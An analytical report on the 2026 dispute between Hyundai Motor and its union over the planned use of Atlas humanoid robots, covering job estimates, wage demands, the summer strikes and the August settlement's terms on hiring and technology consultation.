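A better test is to distribute the robots in proportion to the group's workforce. Hyundai Motor has more than 120,000 employees worldwide, and Kia had 35,747 in Korea in 2024, according to Kia's *Employees*. On that basis, Ulsan would get about 5,600 robots. They would do the work of 11,200 people at full speed and 5,600 at half speed, or between 16% and 32% of the workforce there. The estimate is crude. It overstates Ulsan's share by leaving out Kia's workers abroad and understates it by counting office staff, who are unlikely to work alongside Atlas.

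A loss of 5,600 jobs would still be enormous for one city, but it would happen only if the group brought Atlas to Ulsan and used it there as heavily as anywhere else.

The size of the order suggests that Atlas may well come to Korea eventually. heise online's *Hyundai to deploy 25,000 Atlas robots from Boston Dynamics in factories* presented the robots as intended only for American plants, whereas Lee's report in September described them as intended for production lines around the world. Lee's version is more plausible. The Metaplant had about 1,700 workers in May 2026, according to a report in the Miami Herald, and Hyundai Motor (2025) expected its expansion to create 3,000 more jobs. Even if all of those jobs are at the plant itself, about 2,350 robots working two shifts at full speed could do the work of all 4,700 people. Three American plants of that size could use about 7,000 robots,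 far fewer than 25,000. Unless Atlas is very slow, the group must have had other countries in mind. These could include Korea, where Hyundai's Ulsan plant is one of the largest car plants in the world.

### What happened to jobs at the Metaplant

The Metaplant already uses far more robots than most car plants. Huxiu reported that it had about 750 robots and 1,450 employees when it began production, or about one robot for every two people, compared with about one for every seven at a traditional plant. By May 2026, it had more than 1,000 robots, and its workforce had grown by about 250.

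That is only weak evidence that robots and jobs can grow together, because the plant was new and still increasing its output. The workforce might have grown faster with less automation. The robots there also mainly did welding, carrying and similar work, while people still handled polishing, flexible assembly and quality checks. Atlas is meant to take on some of that assembly.

Growth in Georgia may be a bigger threat to the union than the robots. Choi Ran reported in August that the group was considering an annual capacity of 700,000 to 800,000 vehicles at the Metaplant, up from the planned 500,000. By 2029, the group wanted to build in the United States more than 80% of the cars it sells there, up from 40% in 2024. If American sales stayed the same, imports would fall by at least two thirds. Korean plants would probably bear much of that loss, possibly before Atlas starts assembling cars.

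### What Atlas had shown by late 2026

Payback depends mainly on how much work the robot does, and there was little public evidence about that. In May, Boston Dynamics released a video in which Atlas lifted a 23-kilogram refrigerator and put it on a table. The video shows strength and balance, which matter for handling heavy parts, but one lift isn't enough to estimate how often the robot would drop parts during a shift.

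The group's training centre at the Metaplant began pilot operations in June and full operations on 22 September. Lee said Atlas was learning to prepare materials and sequence parts there. The accounts of the opening don't include the robot's speed or error rate. The group planned to enlarge the centre about tenfold the following year, so it evidently expected much more training before 2028.

In October, Seol (2026), in *[정의선 취임 6년] ②공장 안에선 아틀라스* ("Six years of Euisun Chung: Atlas in the factory"), wrote that Atlas still had to prove it was safe, accurate and economical enough to work with people in a car plant. That seems right. The half-speed case above is only an illustration, and the real figure in the first year could be lower.

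### What robot statistics can and can't show

South Korea already had the world's highest density of industrial robots, with about 1,220 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited by Huxiu. The ratio doesn't show what happened to workers, because it rises both when companies install robots and when they employ fewer people.

To measure the effect on jobs, economists would need to follow similar factories or regions that adopted robots at different rates, and separate the effect of the robots from that of changes in demand. Even a good study would mostly cover fixed robotic arms rather than humanoids.

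Individual examples are also inconclusive. Cheshi cites General Motors, which brought collaborative robots into its Factory Zero plant in Detroit while laying off about 1,000 workers. The article gives no evidence that the robots caused the layoffs, and carmakers also cut staff when their cars sell badly.

### Losing pay without losing a job

Huxiu reported in July that Hyundai had announced no plan to cut jobs because of Atlas. But workers can lose out even without layoffs. If robots took over a tenth of the hours worked by a team of 20, Hyundai could dismiss two people, leave two posts empty when their holders retire, or cut everyone's hours by a tenth. Each option would reduce human work by the same amount, but the loss would fall on the dismissed workers in the first case, on people who might have been hired in the second, and on the whole team in the third.

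Job cuts made by leaving posts unfilled are the easiest for current members to accept, and they would not appear in a count of layoffs. In the August settlement, Hyundai promised to hire 500 new technical workers over two years, Kwon and Hwang reported.

Shorter hours reduce current members' pay at once, because Hyundai has paid its production workers by the hour for nearly 60 years. A transfer can also reduce pay if the new job offers less overtime or night work. This worry was the headline of a July 2026 Financial News article, *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay*.

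The group argues that robots will also create jobs. According to Huxiu, it expects its investment at Saemangeum, which includes a robot factory, to support about 71,000 jobs. That figure covers effects throughout the economy, not just the group's own hiring.

A wage that didn't depend on hours was the most immediate protection for members who expected to keep their jobs. On 8 July, Hyundai and the union agreed to commission a study of a full monthly salary, according to *현대차 노사, '시급제→월급제' 임금체계 개편 검토* ("Hyundai Motor labour and management consider moving from hourly to monthly pay") (Hwang, 2026).

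## How the demand entered the wage talks and the summer strikes

The union turned its January warning into a bargaining demand that spring. Its delegates met in Ulsan on 16 April to finalise the union's 2026 demands, and talks with Hyundai opened on 6 May. By 21 August members were on their first full-day strike in ten years, and newspapers abroad were calling the dispute the car industry's first over humanoid robots.

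### What the union asked for

Most of the demands on the list were about money. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Union Demands Even Larger Performance Bonus Than Samsung Union* (2026), the union wanted 149,600 won more in monthly base pay, a performance bonus worth 30% of the previous year's net profit, and a rise in the regular bonus from 750% to 800% of monthly pay. It also wanted a fixed monthly salary, new hires to replace people who leave, and shorter hours without more intense work. Finally, it wanted to raise the retirement age from 60 to as high as 65, to match the age at which workers can draw the National Pension.

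Hyundai's union asked for 30% of net profit, while Kia's union asked for 30% of operating profit, as Financial News' *We Want 30% of Net Profit* (2026) reported. Hyundai's net profit in 2025 was 10.36 trillion won, so the bonus would have cost 3.11 trillion, more than the 2.6 trillion that Huxiu says Hyundai paid its shareholders. *人形机器人进厂打工遭“排挤”* ("Humanoid robots shut out of factory work", 2026), on the Chinese portal Sina, put the bonus at about 42 million won per worker. That implies about 74,000 recipients, nearly twice the union's membership, presumably because the union wanted the bonus to go to all employees and to the staff of in-house subcontractors.

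The union had asked for 30% of net profit in 2025 too, The Asia Business Daily reported, months before the group set out its timetable for Atlas. The difference in 2026 was the chip industry. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix were paying their workers huge bonuses out of profits from the AI boom, and Samsung's deal in May was worth almost $400,000 per worker at its memory business, according to the Gizmodo article *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots* (Pearl, 2026). Kim Pil-soo, a professor of automotive engineering at Daelim University, told reporters that the union knew many of its demands were unrealistic, but that its members felt left behind by Samsung's workers.

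### How the AI demand differed from the letter

The Korea Times quotes the AI item as a demand for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI". The union wanted explicit assurances that no one would lose a job or face worse working conditions because of new technology. It explained the demand at the eighth session, in early June, when it called for joint discussions on job insecurity and told Hyundai that AI "must not be used as a means to replace workers" (Herald Business's translation).

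| When | What the union asked for | What Hyundai could do if it accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 January, in the letter | No robot without a labour–management agreement | Bring in only the robots the union agreed to |
| Spring, in the list of demands | Guaranteed jobs and working conditions related to AI | Bring in robots, provided that no worker was worse off |
| Early June, at the eighth session | Joint discussions, and no use of AI to replace workers | Bring in robots to assist workers, after talks |

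The formal demand therefore took a softer position on the robots than the letter did, but it was more specific about what members needed. A reliable guarantee could be worth more to a worker than a veto, because the union might use a veto badly or trade it away for a bonus. Such a guarantee could also cost Hyundai a lot, since much of the financial case for Atlas depends on paying fewer wages.

The union's parent body was making similar demands. In April its head, Park Sang-man, told The Korea Times that "no AI deployment should happen without workers at the table". He was asking for a part in the decision, though not clearly for a veto. The parent union's common demands for its chapters' employers were that they give notice before introducing AI into work or personnel management and assess its effects jointly with the union, Herald Business reported in an article on GM Korea. Kia's union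 wanted mandatory consultation on every new technology and a guarantee of total employment. The Hyundai union's AI demand was therefore partly a local version of a wider campaign, and the union might well have made a demand of this kind even if Hyundai had never bought a robot company.

The union kept using the letter's language, however. In July Yoo quoted the union as saying that Atlas could not take a step onto the line "without workers' prior consent". Humanoid Guide's *Hyundai workers seek consent rights on Atlas deployment* also described a demand for formal consent rights. Carscoops' *The AI Robots Won’t Strike, So Hyundai’s Workers Did It First*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, mentioned only "formal negotiations" before robots arrive. The union may have kept the veto for its public statements while asking for guarantees in the talks. That would have made sense as a tactic, because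 Hyundai might actually accept guarantees.

Hyundai gave its first answer at the eighth session. It said that it was too early to predict how AI would affect employment, and that existing laws offered enough protection, naming the Personal Information Protection Act and the AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI. Its caution about predicting employment was reasonable, given how little evidence there was of what Atlas could do in a factory. Its legal argument was weak, because a privacy law may limit what a robot's cameras can record about the people around it but doesn't help a worker whose job the robot takes.

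Pearl was gloomier about the softer demand, describing it as negotiating the terms of surrender before the battle had started. Pearl thought the union might do better to wait, since humanoids could turn out to be poor factory workers, and their failure would strengthen the case for human labour more than any negotiator could. But if Atlas works well in Georgia, a union that waited will have to bargain with a company that already knows how many workers it can do without.

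### How a fixed salary would protect hourly workers

Hyundai pays by the hour, with extra for overtime and night shifts, so robots can reduce a worker's income just by taking over some of the hours.

Suppose a worker earns 20,000 won an hour for 160 regular hours a month, and time and a half for another 20 hours of overtime. The worker makes 3.2 million won in regular pay and 600,000 won in overtime, or 3.8 million won in total. If a robot takes over the overtime work, the worker's pay falls to 3.2 million won, a loss of 16%. With a fixed monthly salary of 3.8 million won, the worker would earn the same amount for 20 fewer hours of work.

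The protection depends on how high the two sides set the salary. If they based it on regular hours alone, the worker in this example would take the 16% cut at once. In a busy year, the worker would also earn less on a fixed salary than under the hourly system, where 40 hours of overtime would have brought in 4.4 million won. A fixed salary also doesn't protect workers who lose their jobs.

The risk for Hyundai is that workers who earn the same however much they work have less reason to accept extra hours. Experts cited by The Korea Times warned that productivity could suffer, according to Slashdot's *Hyundai Claims Humanoid Robot Plan Is Not Part of Talks*, which reprints part of a report by the technology site Ars Technica.

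This pay demand was the one most closely tied to robots, but its origins were older. The Asia Business Daily's *Base Pay Raised by 100,000 Won* reported that the September 2025 settlement had already set up a joint task force on shorter hours and the wage system. On 8 July 2026, Hyundai agreed to study a monthly salary, with a task force to follow. This gave the union a more definite subject for the discussion but no date or amount.

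### The breakdown and the June vote

The union declared on 12 June that the talks had broken down because Hyundai would not make a combined offer on its demands. It was particularly angry about a package of 12 separate items, which it called the minimum for any progress. The union's leader, Lee Jong-cheol, said the lack of an offer after more than a month proved that management had "no will to negotiate" (Choi, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Company labor union declares breakdown in this year's wage negotiations*). But Lee kept working-level talks and the employment stability committee open, so the two sides could still discuss job security while the union prepared to strike.

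Members voted on 24 June. News reports put the vote in favour at either about 86% or about 92%, and both figures are probably right. The union's figure, 86.65%, is a share of all eligible members, which is the measure that counts in law. The Next Web's *Hyundai workers vote to strike over robot fears* (2026) gives 92%, which would be the same number of votes as a share of ballots cast if about 37,400 members voted, a turnout of roughly 94%.

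State mediators ended their efforts on 25 June, which gave the union the right to strike. The strike ballot covered the whole list of demands, so we can't tell from the result how many members would have voted to strike over robots alone. Lee Min-hyung reported that the union was threatening a walkout unless Hyundai accepted the AI demand, and called automation a "new core agenda". A columnist in Asia Business Daily wrote the same day that demands for base pay and bonuses had raised tensions at the Ulsan plant "as in previous years".

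### Management's offers and the strikes

Hyundai made its third offer at the 15th session, on 8 July. It offered to raise monthly base pay by 89,000 won and give workers a bonus of 350% of monthly pay plus 10 million won, and 15 company shares. The increase in base pay was about 60% of what the union wanted. Hyundai pointed to a fall of about 19.5% in operating profit in 2025 and weak sales in the first half of 2026, while the union said that real wages had to keep up with inflation. The union rejected the offer and called its first strikes.

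By the time workers walked out, robots were among the subjects on which the two sides were closest. Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor union to stage two-hour partial strikes daily* (2026) reports that they had agreed to work on job stability ahead of future changes in the industry, and to improve working conditions when AI is introduced. This agreement was vague and fell well short of guaranteeing employment. The article names the pay rise and the bonuses as the biggest remaining issues, followed by the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed members.

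| Dates (2026) | Stoppage in each shift |
| --- | --- |
| 13–15 July | 2 hours a day |
| 20–22 July | 4 hours a day |
| 29–31 July | 4 hours a day, as scheduled |
| 12 August | 4 hours |
| 21 August | 8 hours, the full shift |

Each hour in the table means two hours of lost production, because the early and late shifts both stopped. The first three days therefore add up to 12 hours of lost production, or about 5,500 cars at the rate of about 460 an hour that Huxiu takes from Yonhap. That is close to the roughly 5,000 cars that Huxiu estimated in July from earlier strikes.

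Hyundai's head of domestic production, Choi Yeong-il, responded that past strikes had brought "nothing but irreversible production losses, lost wages and harsh criticism" and said the company would not make up the strikers' lost pay. The union doubled the daily stoppage the following week.

The evidence for the stoppages of 29–31 July is weaker, because Akrostec (2026), a market-news site, reports only that the union had scheduled them. Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor and management reach tentative wage agreement after 111 days* (2026) shows workers leaving the Ulsan plant four hours early on 12 August. The days in the table add up to 42 hours per shift, but The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) gives a total of 60, so the union must have stopped work for at least 18 more hours on other days, most likely in August.

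A 16th session ended without a deal, and on 21 August the union called both shifts out on strike for the whole day. About 39,000 members took part, including office staff, and some rallied at the company's headquarters in Seoul. All the lines at Ulsan, Asan and Jeonju stopped for 16 hours, which at the same rate means about 7,400 lost cars. The estimated loss for the whole summer is 55,200 cars, a figure Huxiu's summary wrongly attributes to the one-day strike.

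On the day of the full strike, Huxiu described the same offer Hyundai had made on 8 July, so six weeks of partial strikes had apparently not changed the company's offer on base pay. The union announced further four-hour stoppages for 24 and 25 August. The estimate of lost cars did not change between 21 August and 25 August, when the two sides reached a tentative deal, so these stoppages may never have taken place.

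### Where the "first robot strike" label came from

The description of the July walkouts as "the car industry's first factory stoppage addressing humanoid robots" comes from The Wall Street Journal of 15 July. The paper had good evidence that robots mattered to the union. Byun Jun-hwan, one of the union's main negotiators, said "we have to prepare to ensure there are safeguards in place". Signs in Ulsan called for "pre-emptive action" on robots, and when the talks began in May, workers had shouted for job security against future industrial shifts.

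The word "addressing" allows for robots being one subject of the strike among several, but other reports tied the strike more closely to them. Semafor's *Hyundai workers in South Korea strike over humanoids* (2026) names only robots in its title, although its text mentions the impasse on wages and bonuses. Forbes called it the first strike "induced" by humanoid robots, according to AfMA's *Hyundai workers strike over deployment of humanoid robots*. Yoo's Korean report gave opposition to Atlas as the only cause and dated the start of the strike to 15 July. The union had been stopping work since 13 July, and on the 15th it joined a general strike by its parent, the metal workers' union. The parent union had announced that strike by early June, before Hyundai's workers had voted.

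On 16 July, Ars Technica's *Fear of humanoid robots spurs human workers to strike at Hyundai* (2026) said that negotiations "broke down over plans to deploy humanoid robots". Hyundai disputed such reports in a statement to the site, and *Hyundai claims humanoid robot plan is not part of talks* (2026) published its response on 22 July. This appears to be the source of the reply that other outlets repeated. In Ars Technica's summary, Hyundai said the union's demands focused on compensation, such as wages, bonuses and a later retirement age. It added that the possible use of robots in Korean plants was "not part of the current labor-management discussions".

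Hyundai also said in the statement that its current plan covered only the first use of Atlas at the Metaplant in Georgia, starting in 2028. It would make any later decisions about other sites "in dialogue with the employees and workforce representatives at those sites". This came closer to answering the January letter than anything Hyundai had said publicly in the spring, but a promise of consultation did not give the union the right to refuse the robots.

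Hyundai's claim about the talks is defensible if read narrowly, because the company had not proposed to bring Atlas to Korea and so there was no deployment to negotiate. But its account of the demands left out the guarantees on AI. The union had put these on its list, and the two sides had debated them in June and reached a partial understanding on them two weeks before the statement. A Hyundai official had also said on 13 July that the two sides had agreed to study the robot question together. Hyundai had reasons to play the subject down. It was about to sell Atlas to other manufacturers, and it would not have wanted to concede that a union could bargain over its choice of machines.

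### How much of the dispute was about robots

The union would very probably have gone on strike in 2026 even without Atlas. It struck in September 2025 over pay and retirement, when Hyundai had no public timetable for using humanoids. Pay was also the main unsettled issue when the union called the July strikes. *Hyundai Motor, Kia, GM Korea on verge of strike* (Lee, 2026) reported that workers at Kia and GM Korea were close to striking at the same time. GM Korea has no part in the plan for Atlas.

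Some of the pay demands may really have been about robots. The Wall Street Journal treated the fixed salary as protection against automation, and this is convincing, even though talks on the wage system began earlier. Pearl makes a similar case for the later retirement age, which would keep more members on the payroll for longer if Hyundai shrinks its workforce by not replacing people who retire. That may have been an extra attraction, but a simpler explanation is that workers who must leave at 60 and can't draw a pension until as late as 65 face up to five years without a regular wage or a pension. The union had also been asking for a later retirement age before the group set out that timetable.

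The full-day strike in August was meant to highlight the demand on retirement, according to a Reuters report cited in Carscoops' *Hyundai Workers Go On Strike For The First Time In A Decade*. Bonuses and protection against automation were also among the demands. The strike was part of a joint action at about 50 sites, including Kia and parts suppliers.

The robot issue may have done more to prolong the dispute than to start it. Lee Min-hyung gives the length of the 2025 strikes as 16 hours. If that figure counts both shifts, as seems likely, the comparable figure for 2026 is 120 hours, more than seven times as long. Members were more willing to lose pay, perhaps because of fear of Atlas, the chip workers' bonuses, or both. The union also had a new leader with a reputation as a hardliner, and Hyundai, with its profits falling, had less money to offer. The public record doesn't show how much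 each factor contributed. Judging by the order of events, I think robots were a real but secondary issue, well behind pay.

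## What the August settlement gave the union and what followed

Hyundai and the union reached a tentative deal on 25 August 2026 after overnight talks at the Ulsan plant, and members approved it on 31 August. Hyundai agreed to pay workers more and promised to hire 500 people, share information about new technology and discuss its effects on jobs. The deal did not include the veto over robots that the union had claimed in January.

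When the talks resumed on 24 August, the union postponed the stoppages planned for that day and the next (Lee Yun-hwa, *Hyundai Motor Reaches Tentative Labor-Management Agreement*, 2026). The full-day strike on 21 August was therefore the last before the deal.

### Pay and the vote

Monthly base pay rises by 100,000 won. Workers also get a bonus of 400% of monthly base pay plus 12.7 million won, 15 shares and 500,000 won in welfare points. The union valued the whole package at 40.84 million won per member, according to Herald Economy's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결* (2026) ("Hyundai labour and management conclude this year's wage talks").

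The Asia Business Daily reported that the 2025 settlement included the same rise in base pay but a bigger bonus, of 450% plus 15.8 million won. In 2026 the union went on strike for far longer and got a smaller cash bonus, although Hyundai's profits had fallen since the 2025 settlement.

Of the union's 39,638 members, 31,166 voted. Choi reported that 19,183 (61.55%) voted for the deal and 11,914 against, with 69 invalid votes. Those in favour made up 48% of all members, so a settlement, unlike a strike, evidently doesn't need the support of a majority of the whole membership.

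The 2026 vote result was normal for Hyundai. Members approved the 2022 deal, reached without a strike, with 61.9% in favor, according to Choi's *Hyundai Motor Labor and Management Conclude Wage Negotiations Without Strikes*, and the 2023 deal with 58.8%, according to Asia Economy's *Hyundai Motor Company Reaches Uncontested Labor-Management Agreement*. World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers' union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) calls the 2026 vote close and takes it as a sign of significant opposition. Turnout is better evidence of disappointment, since it fell from 84% in 2022 to 79% in 2026.

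### What the two sides agreed about robots

According to Hyundai's statement, which The Korea Times published in English, the two sides will be open with each other about new projects and their progress, and will deal with industry changes together.

The Korean reports are slightly more specific. Kwon (2026) reports in *현대차 노사 임협 잠정합의* ("Hyundai labour and management reach tentative wage deal") that Hyundai will share (*gongyu*) its progress on new technologies as well as new businesses. In *현대차 임협 111일만 극적 봉합* ("Hyundai wage talks patched up after 111 days"), Ham (2026) considers it significant that the two sides put their joint response (*gongdong daeeung*) in writing. In these reports, *hapui* (agreement) refers only to what the two sides settled that night, not to a condition that Hyundai must meet before it brings in a robot.

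Reuters, which saw the agreement, reported that the two sides also agreed to discuss employment matters when Hyundai rolls out new businesses (*Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes*, AsiaOne, 2026). This is the most useful of the robot terms for the union because it concerns jobs and obliges Hyundai to talk with the union as well as inform it.

| What the union wanted | What the August deal contains | What the union can do with it |
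| --- | --- | --- |
| No robot without a labour–management agreement (January) | Shared information on new businesses and technologies, and a joint response | Learn of plans and comment on them |
| Protection from "employment shocks" (January) | Talks on employment when new businesses start, and 500 hires | Bargain over the effects, without a right to refuse |
| Guaranteed jobs and working conditions related to AI (spring) | No guarantee in the reported terms | Ask again |
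| No transfer of production to Georgia without agreement (January) | No such limit in the reported terms | Rely on older agreements, if they cover it |

The deal therefore gives the union information and consultation, but nothing in the reported terms prevents Hyundai from installing a robot if the union disagrees.

Even the consultation requirement might not cover Atlas. Putting the robot on an existing assembly line would clearly introduce new technology, but it is not obviously a new business, so Hyundai could argue that it must discuss employment only when it starts something like a hydrogen or battery operation. The union would have a good reply, because Reuters presented the clause as the answer to its demand for job security related to AI. The reference to new business may come from the special accord that the two sides were close to signing in July, which covered batteries and hydrogen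 as well as AI.

The union also made a concession by agreeing with Hyundai that physical AI and robotics are essential to the company's competitiveness, a point Edaily put in its headline. Financial News put it more strongly, reporting that both sides accepted the new technologies as unavoidable for survival. In January the union had told its members that Atlas was unwelcome whatever the circumstances. It can still argue over terms, but would now find it hard to argue that Hyundai shouldn't use such robots at all. The two sides also promised to work together on productivity and reforming how the plants operate, which could help Hyundai as much as the information helps the union.

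An earlier pact gives some idea of how effective such wording is. In 2023, Hyundai and the union signed a special agreement on new businesses, partly to calm fears that electric cars would eliminate jobs making engines and transmissions, according to Asia Economy's *Hyundai Motor Labor and Management, Special Agreement for Future Co-Growth*. Three years later, Hyundai still proposed its large cut in transmission output at Ulsan. The pact had not kept the work there, though the union was able to contest the cut before it happened.

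Kia's workers had also asked for firm guarantees, and they did no better on robots. *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의* ("Hyundai and Kia reach tentative deals"; Hong, 2026) reports that their union reached a tentative deal on 25 August, with a separate accord in which the two sides promise to respond jointly to industrial change and to try to turn competitiveness into job security. Financial News' *Hyundai Motor Company Reaches Wage Settlement* (2026) describes Hyundai as the last of Korea's five carmakers to finish, so Kia had also settled by early September.

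### 500 hires against 2,000 retirements a year

Hyundai will hire 200 technical (production) workers in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. Kwon and Hwang reported that more than 2,000 plant workers reach retirement age each year, so the hires will replace at most one in eight of those who retire in 2027 and 2028.

Some retirees stay on, which complicates the calculation. Hyundai has rehired retired workers under a "senior contract worker" programme since 2019, according to Herald Business, and the 2025 settlement kept the rule that they can stay for one year and then a second. This only delays departures, because while the people who turn 60 in 2027 and 2028 work on as contract staff, those who turned 60 in 2025 and 2026 finish their two extra years and leave.

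The table shows this calculation for 2027 and 2028 combined, assuming exactly 2,000 retirements a year. The reports don't give the number of retirees who accept the offer, so the cases show the two extremes. The last case also assumes, purely for illustration, that only 1,500 people a year retired in 2025 and 2026.

| Case | People leaving for good | New hires | Change in workforce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
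| Nobody returns after retirement | 4,000 | 500 | −3,500 |
| Everyone returns for two years | 4,000 | 500 | −3,500 |
| Everyone returns, but earlier retirements were fewer | 3,000 | 500 | −2,500 |

A fall of 3,500 over two years fits the recent trend. The union had 46,413 members at its vote in July 2022 and 39,638 in August 2026, a loss of about 1,650 a year. Membership fell even though Hyundai was hiring during that time. According to Lokmat Times' *Hyundai Motor, labour union agree to hire 1,100 new plant workers* (2024), the company agreed in 2024 to hire 1,100 plant workers by 2026. That is more than twice as many as in the new deal.

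By the rough estimate given earlier, robots running at half human speed might do the work of 5,600 people at Ulsan. If the workforce keeps shrinking by 1,750 a year, Hyundai would lose that many workers in a little over three years without dismissing anyone, although the retirements are spread over all its Korean plants.

The 500 jobs are still a real concession. Hyundai is about to move many workers because it is rebuilding Ulsan's Plant 1 and Line 42, and a company in that position might prefer to hire nobody. But Lee Jin-sil (2026), in *현대차, 2027~2028년 기술직 500명 채용* ("Hyundai to hire 500 technical workers in 2027–2028"), described the hires as a way to fill gaps left by retirements and staff a new plant, after repeated requests from the union. By that account, Hyundai would have needed at least some of these people with or without Atlas.

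A later retirement age could affect these numbers more than the new hires do. Hyundai agreed to raise the age from 60 when the National Assembly changes the law, without extending the "wage peak" system, which cuts older workers' pay in their final years. Raising the age to 62 might not keep many more people in the plants, because retirees can already be rehired until that age, but they would stay as regular employees instead of on contracts. Raising it to 65 would keep up to three more years' worth of retirees, or about 6,000 people, which is 12 times the number of new hires, though lawmakers may well phase in the increase slowly.

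### What the strikes cost

Each member who joined every strike stopped work for 60 hours, so the two shifts together lost 120 hours of production. The usual industry estimate is that Hyundai lost 55,200 cars, about 1.3% of the 4.16 million it planned to sell in 2026, and at least 2.3 trillion won in sales. That is fewer cars but more money than it lost in the 2012 strike.

The estimate of 55,200 lost cars seems to come from multiplying 120 hours by 460 cars an hour, not from counting missing cars. Money Today's *Performance bonus of 400% plus 12.7 million won* (2026) attributes a loss of about 55,000 cars to both the strikes and the refusal of weekend overtime. But the multiplication doesn't include overtime, so the true loss may be somewhat higher.

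Other reports give lower figures:

- Financial News has 54,000 cars, which implies 450 an hour. Its English page puts the lost sales at 20.128 billion won, or about 370,000 won per car. This is surely a translation error for 2.0128 trillion.
- The Korean agency Newsis estimated $1.6 billion, according to The New Indian Express' *Hyundai reaches tentative deal with workers after strikes* (2026). At the exchange rate of that week, this is about 2.2 trillion won, so it hardly differs from the usual estimate.
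- Lee Min-hyung (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, wrote "more than 1 trillion won". That is compatible with 2.3 trillion, and may be a figure from earlier in the dispute.

All of these figures are for lost sales, not lost profits. Hyundai didn't have to pay the strikers or buy parts for cars it didn't build, and it can recover some of the output with extra shifts. Its suppliers had no say in the dispute and may have found the stoppages harder to absorb. Ham reported that financial trouble was spreading from one supplier to the next.

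Members probably gained more from the strikes than they lost in wages. The World Socialist Web Site gives their average basic pay as 40.45 million won a year. At that rate, 60 unpaid hours cost each member about 1.2 million won, not counting any weekend overtime they refused. Between its 8 July offer and the final deal, Hyundai raised the lump sum by 2.7 million won and the bonus by half a month's pay (about 1.7 million), and added 500,000 won in welfare points. These improvements total 4.9 million won, about four times what a member lost, although Hyundai would probably have improved its offer somewhat without strikes.

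Kia's union got an almost identical package. Its bonuses also add up to 400% plus 12.7 million won, and Hong expected the deal to give Kia a sixth straight year without a strike. Kia's workers may still have benefited from the strikes at Hyundai. Kia's offer of 20 August was slightly lower, and according to Money Today's *After a full-scale strike, Hyundai Motor's performance bonus comes to light* (2026), Kia was likely to follow whatever Hyundai agreed.

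### Who gained from the deal

Kwon and Hwang read the settlement as a trade in which the company got automation and the union got jobs. They think the union wanted to prevent a sudden loss of jobs rather than to stop automation itself. This reading fits the union's spring demands much better than its January letter. But the trade was uneven, because the union accepted in principle a technology that Hyundai may use for decades and received in return enough hires to cover about three months of retirements.

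Hyundai apologised to shareholders, customers and suppliers for the strikes, and presented the deal as a way to prevent further damage and proceed with launching new cars. The union told the news agency AFP that the company had agreed to partly meet its demands. The statement, as The New Indian Express reported it, covers pay and retirement but not robots, which supports the view that pay mattered more to the union than Atlas in the end.

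The harshest criticism came from the World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication, which called the deal a sellout and the promises on hiring and retirement worthless because they lie in the future. It pointed out that Hyundai had cut nearly 10,000 jobs in a decade, which is consistent with the fall in union membership. The 500 promised hires equal about 5% of the jobs cut. But a dated promise of 200 and then 300 jobs is easy to check, so Hyundai would face consequences for breaking it. The site's doubts about the union's valuation of the package are better supported. In 2024 the union claimed that its deal was worth more than 50 million won per worker, while a Hyundai insider told the press it was worth about 10 million.

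Hyundai also agreed to withdraw all ten of the provisional asset seizures it had obtained to secure damages claims over union activities. The union puts their total at 21.37 billion won, Lee Yun-hwa reported. Critics paid less attention to this term, but it could matter in a future dispute over robots. Together with the new legal limits on damages, it makes a strike less frightening for the union's leaders, though it doesn't make a strike against the robots themselves any more lawful.

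### Atlas after the settlement

In the autumn, Hyundai Motor Group continued preparing Atlas for work, and the settlement doesn't seem to have changed its timetable. Lee reported that when the training centre in Georgia opened fully, three weeks after the vote, Atlas was still due to start assembling parts by 2030.

In October the group set up an "RX Business Strategy Team" to oversee its robotics strategy worldwide, under the slogan "Robotics Everything". Tsai (2026) reported in *Hyundai creates RX team to accelerate Atlas humanoid robot production* that the group was speeding up its plans to mass-produce and sell Atlas. The union's new right to information may be limited because the group decides the robot strategy, while the union's agreement is with Hyundai Motor Company. The company could say it has nothing to share until the group plans to put robots in one of the company's plants.

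On 17 November, Boston Dynamics announced a test of Atlas at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, which will be the robot's first trial outside the car industry. The aim is to find out which tasks Atlas can do in a chip plant and what conditions it needs there. The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reports that two Spot robots carried out over 90,000 inspections at the chipmaker's Singapore plant with a success rate of 99%, but this doesn't show how well Atlas would handle parts.

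Sales of Atlas to other companies could both help and hurt the union. They would make Hyundai's robot business less dependent on its own car plants, so the group could wait longer before using the robot in Ulsan. But they would also make the robot cheaper and add to its operating experience, which would strengthen the case for using it in Korea. Neither the September report on the training centre nor The Korea Daily's report on the chip plant quotes the union.

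### The Genesis line

Choi Ran (2026) reported in *현대차 울산 제네시스 생산라인 멈춰* ("Genesis line at Hyundai's Ulsan plant stops") that a staffing dispute stopped part of the line that assembles Genesis luxury cars at Ulsan's Plant 5 on 2 November. The dispute was unrelated to Atlas.

Before Hyundai builds a new model, management and the workers' delegates discuss how many people the line will need. They call this "man-hour" consultation because it starts from the labour each car takes. Hyundai wanted to begin making a hybrid version of the G80 saloon and an updated G90. Management claimed that the delegates had refused to take part, and at 9 a.m. it began sending test cars down the line anyway. The union side reportedly objected that Hyundai had forced the cars onto the line before the consultation was over. Some workers also feared that the new models would need fewer people.

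At 10:05, Hyundai told everyone in the Genesis assembly department that it would not pay them while the line was stopped. It blamed the delegates for the stoppage and urged people to return to normal production. The line was still down when Choi Ran's report appeared that afternoon, so it doesn't cover how the dispute ended.

What the union won over robots in August resembles the consultation on the Genesis line, where Hyundai went ahead once it decided that the talks were making no progress. It might well do the same with Atlas. But the union's delegates could stop production within about an hour, whatever their formal rights. They did so over a few test cars and an unsettled number of jobs, and a group of robots arriving at Ulsan would surely provoke at least as strong a reaction. Hyundai therefore has a practical reason to seek agreement even where it only has to consult the union.

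The plan to move production of the Palisade hybrid to the United States in 2027 will test the August terms sooner than Atlas will. If the talks on replacement work produce firm commitments for the workers who build it, the union will have some evidence that consultation can protect jobs.

### The talks of 2027

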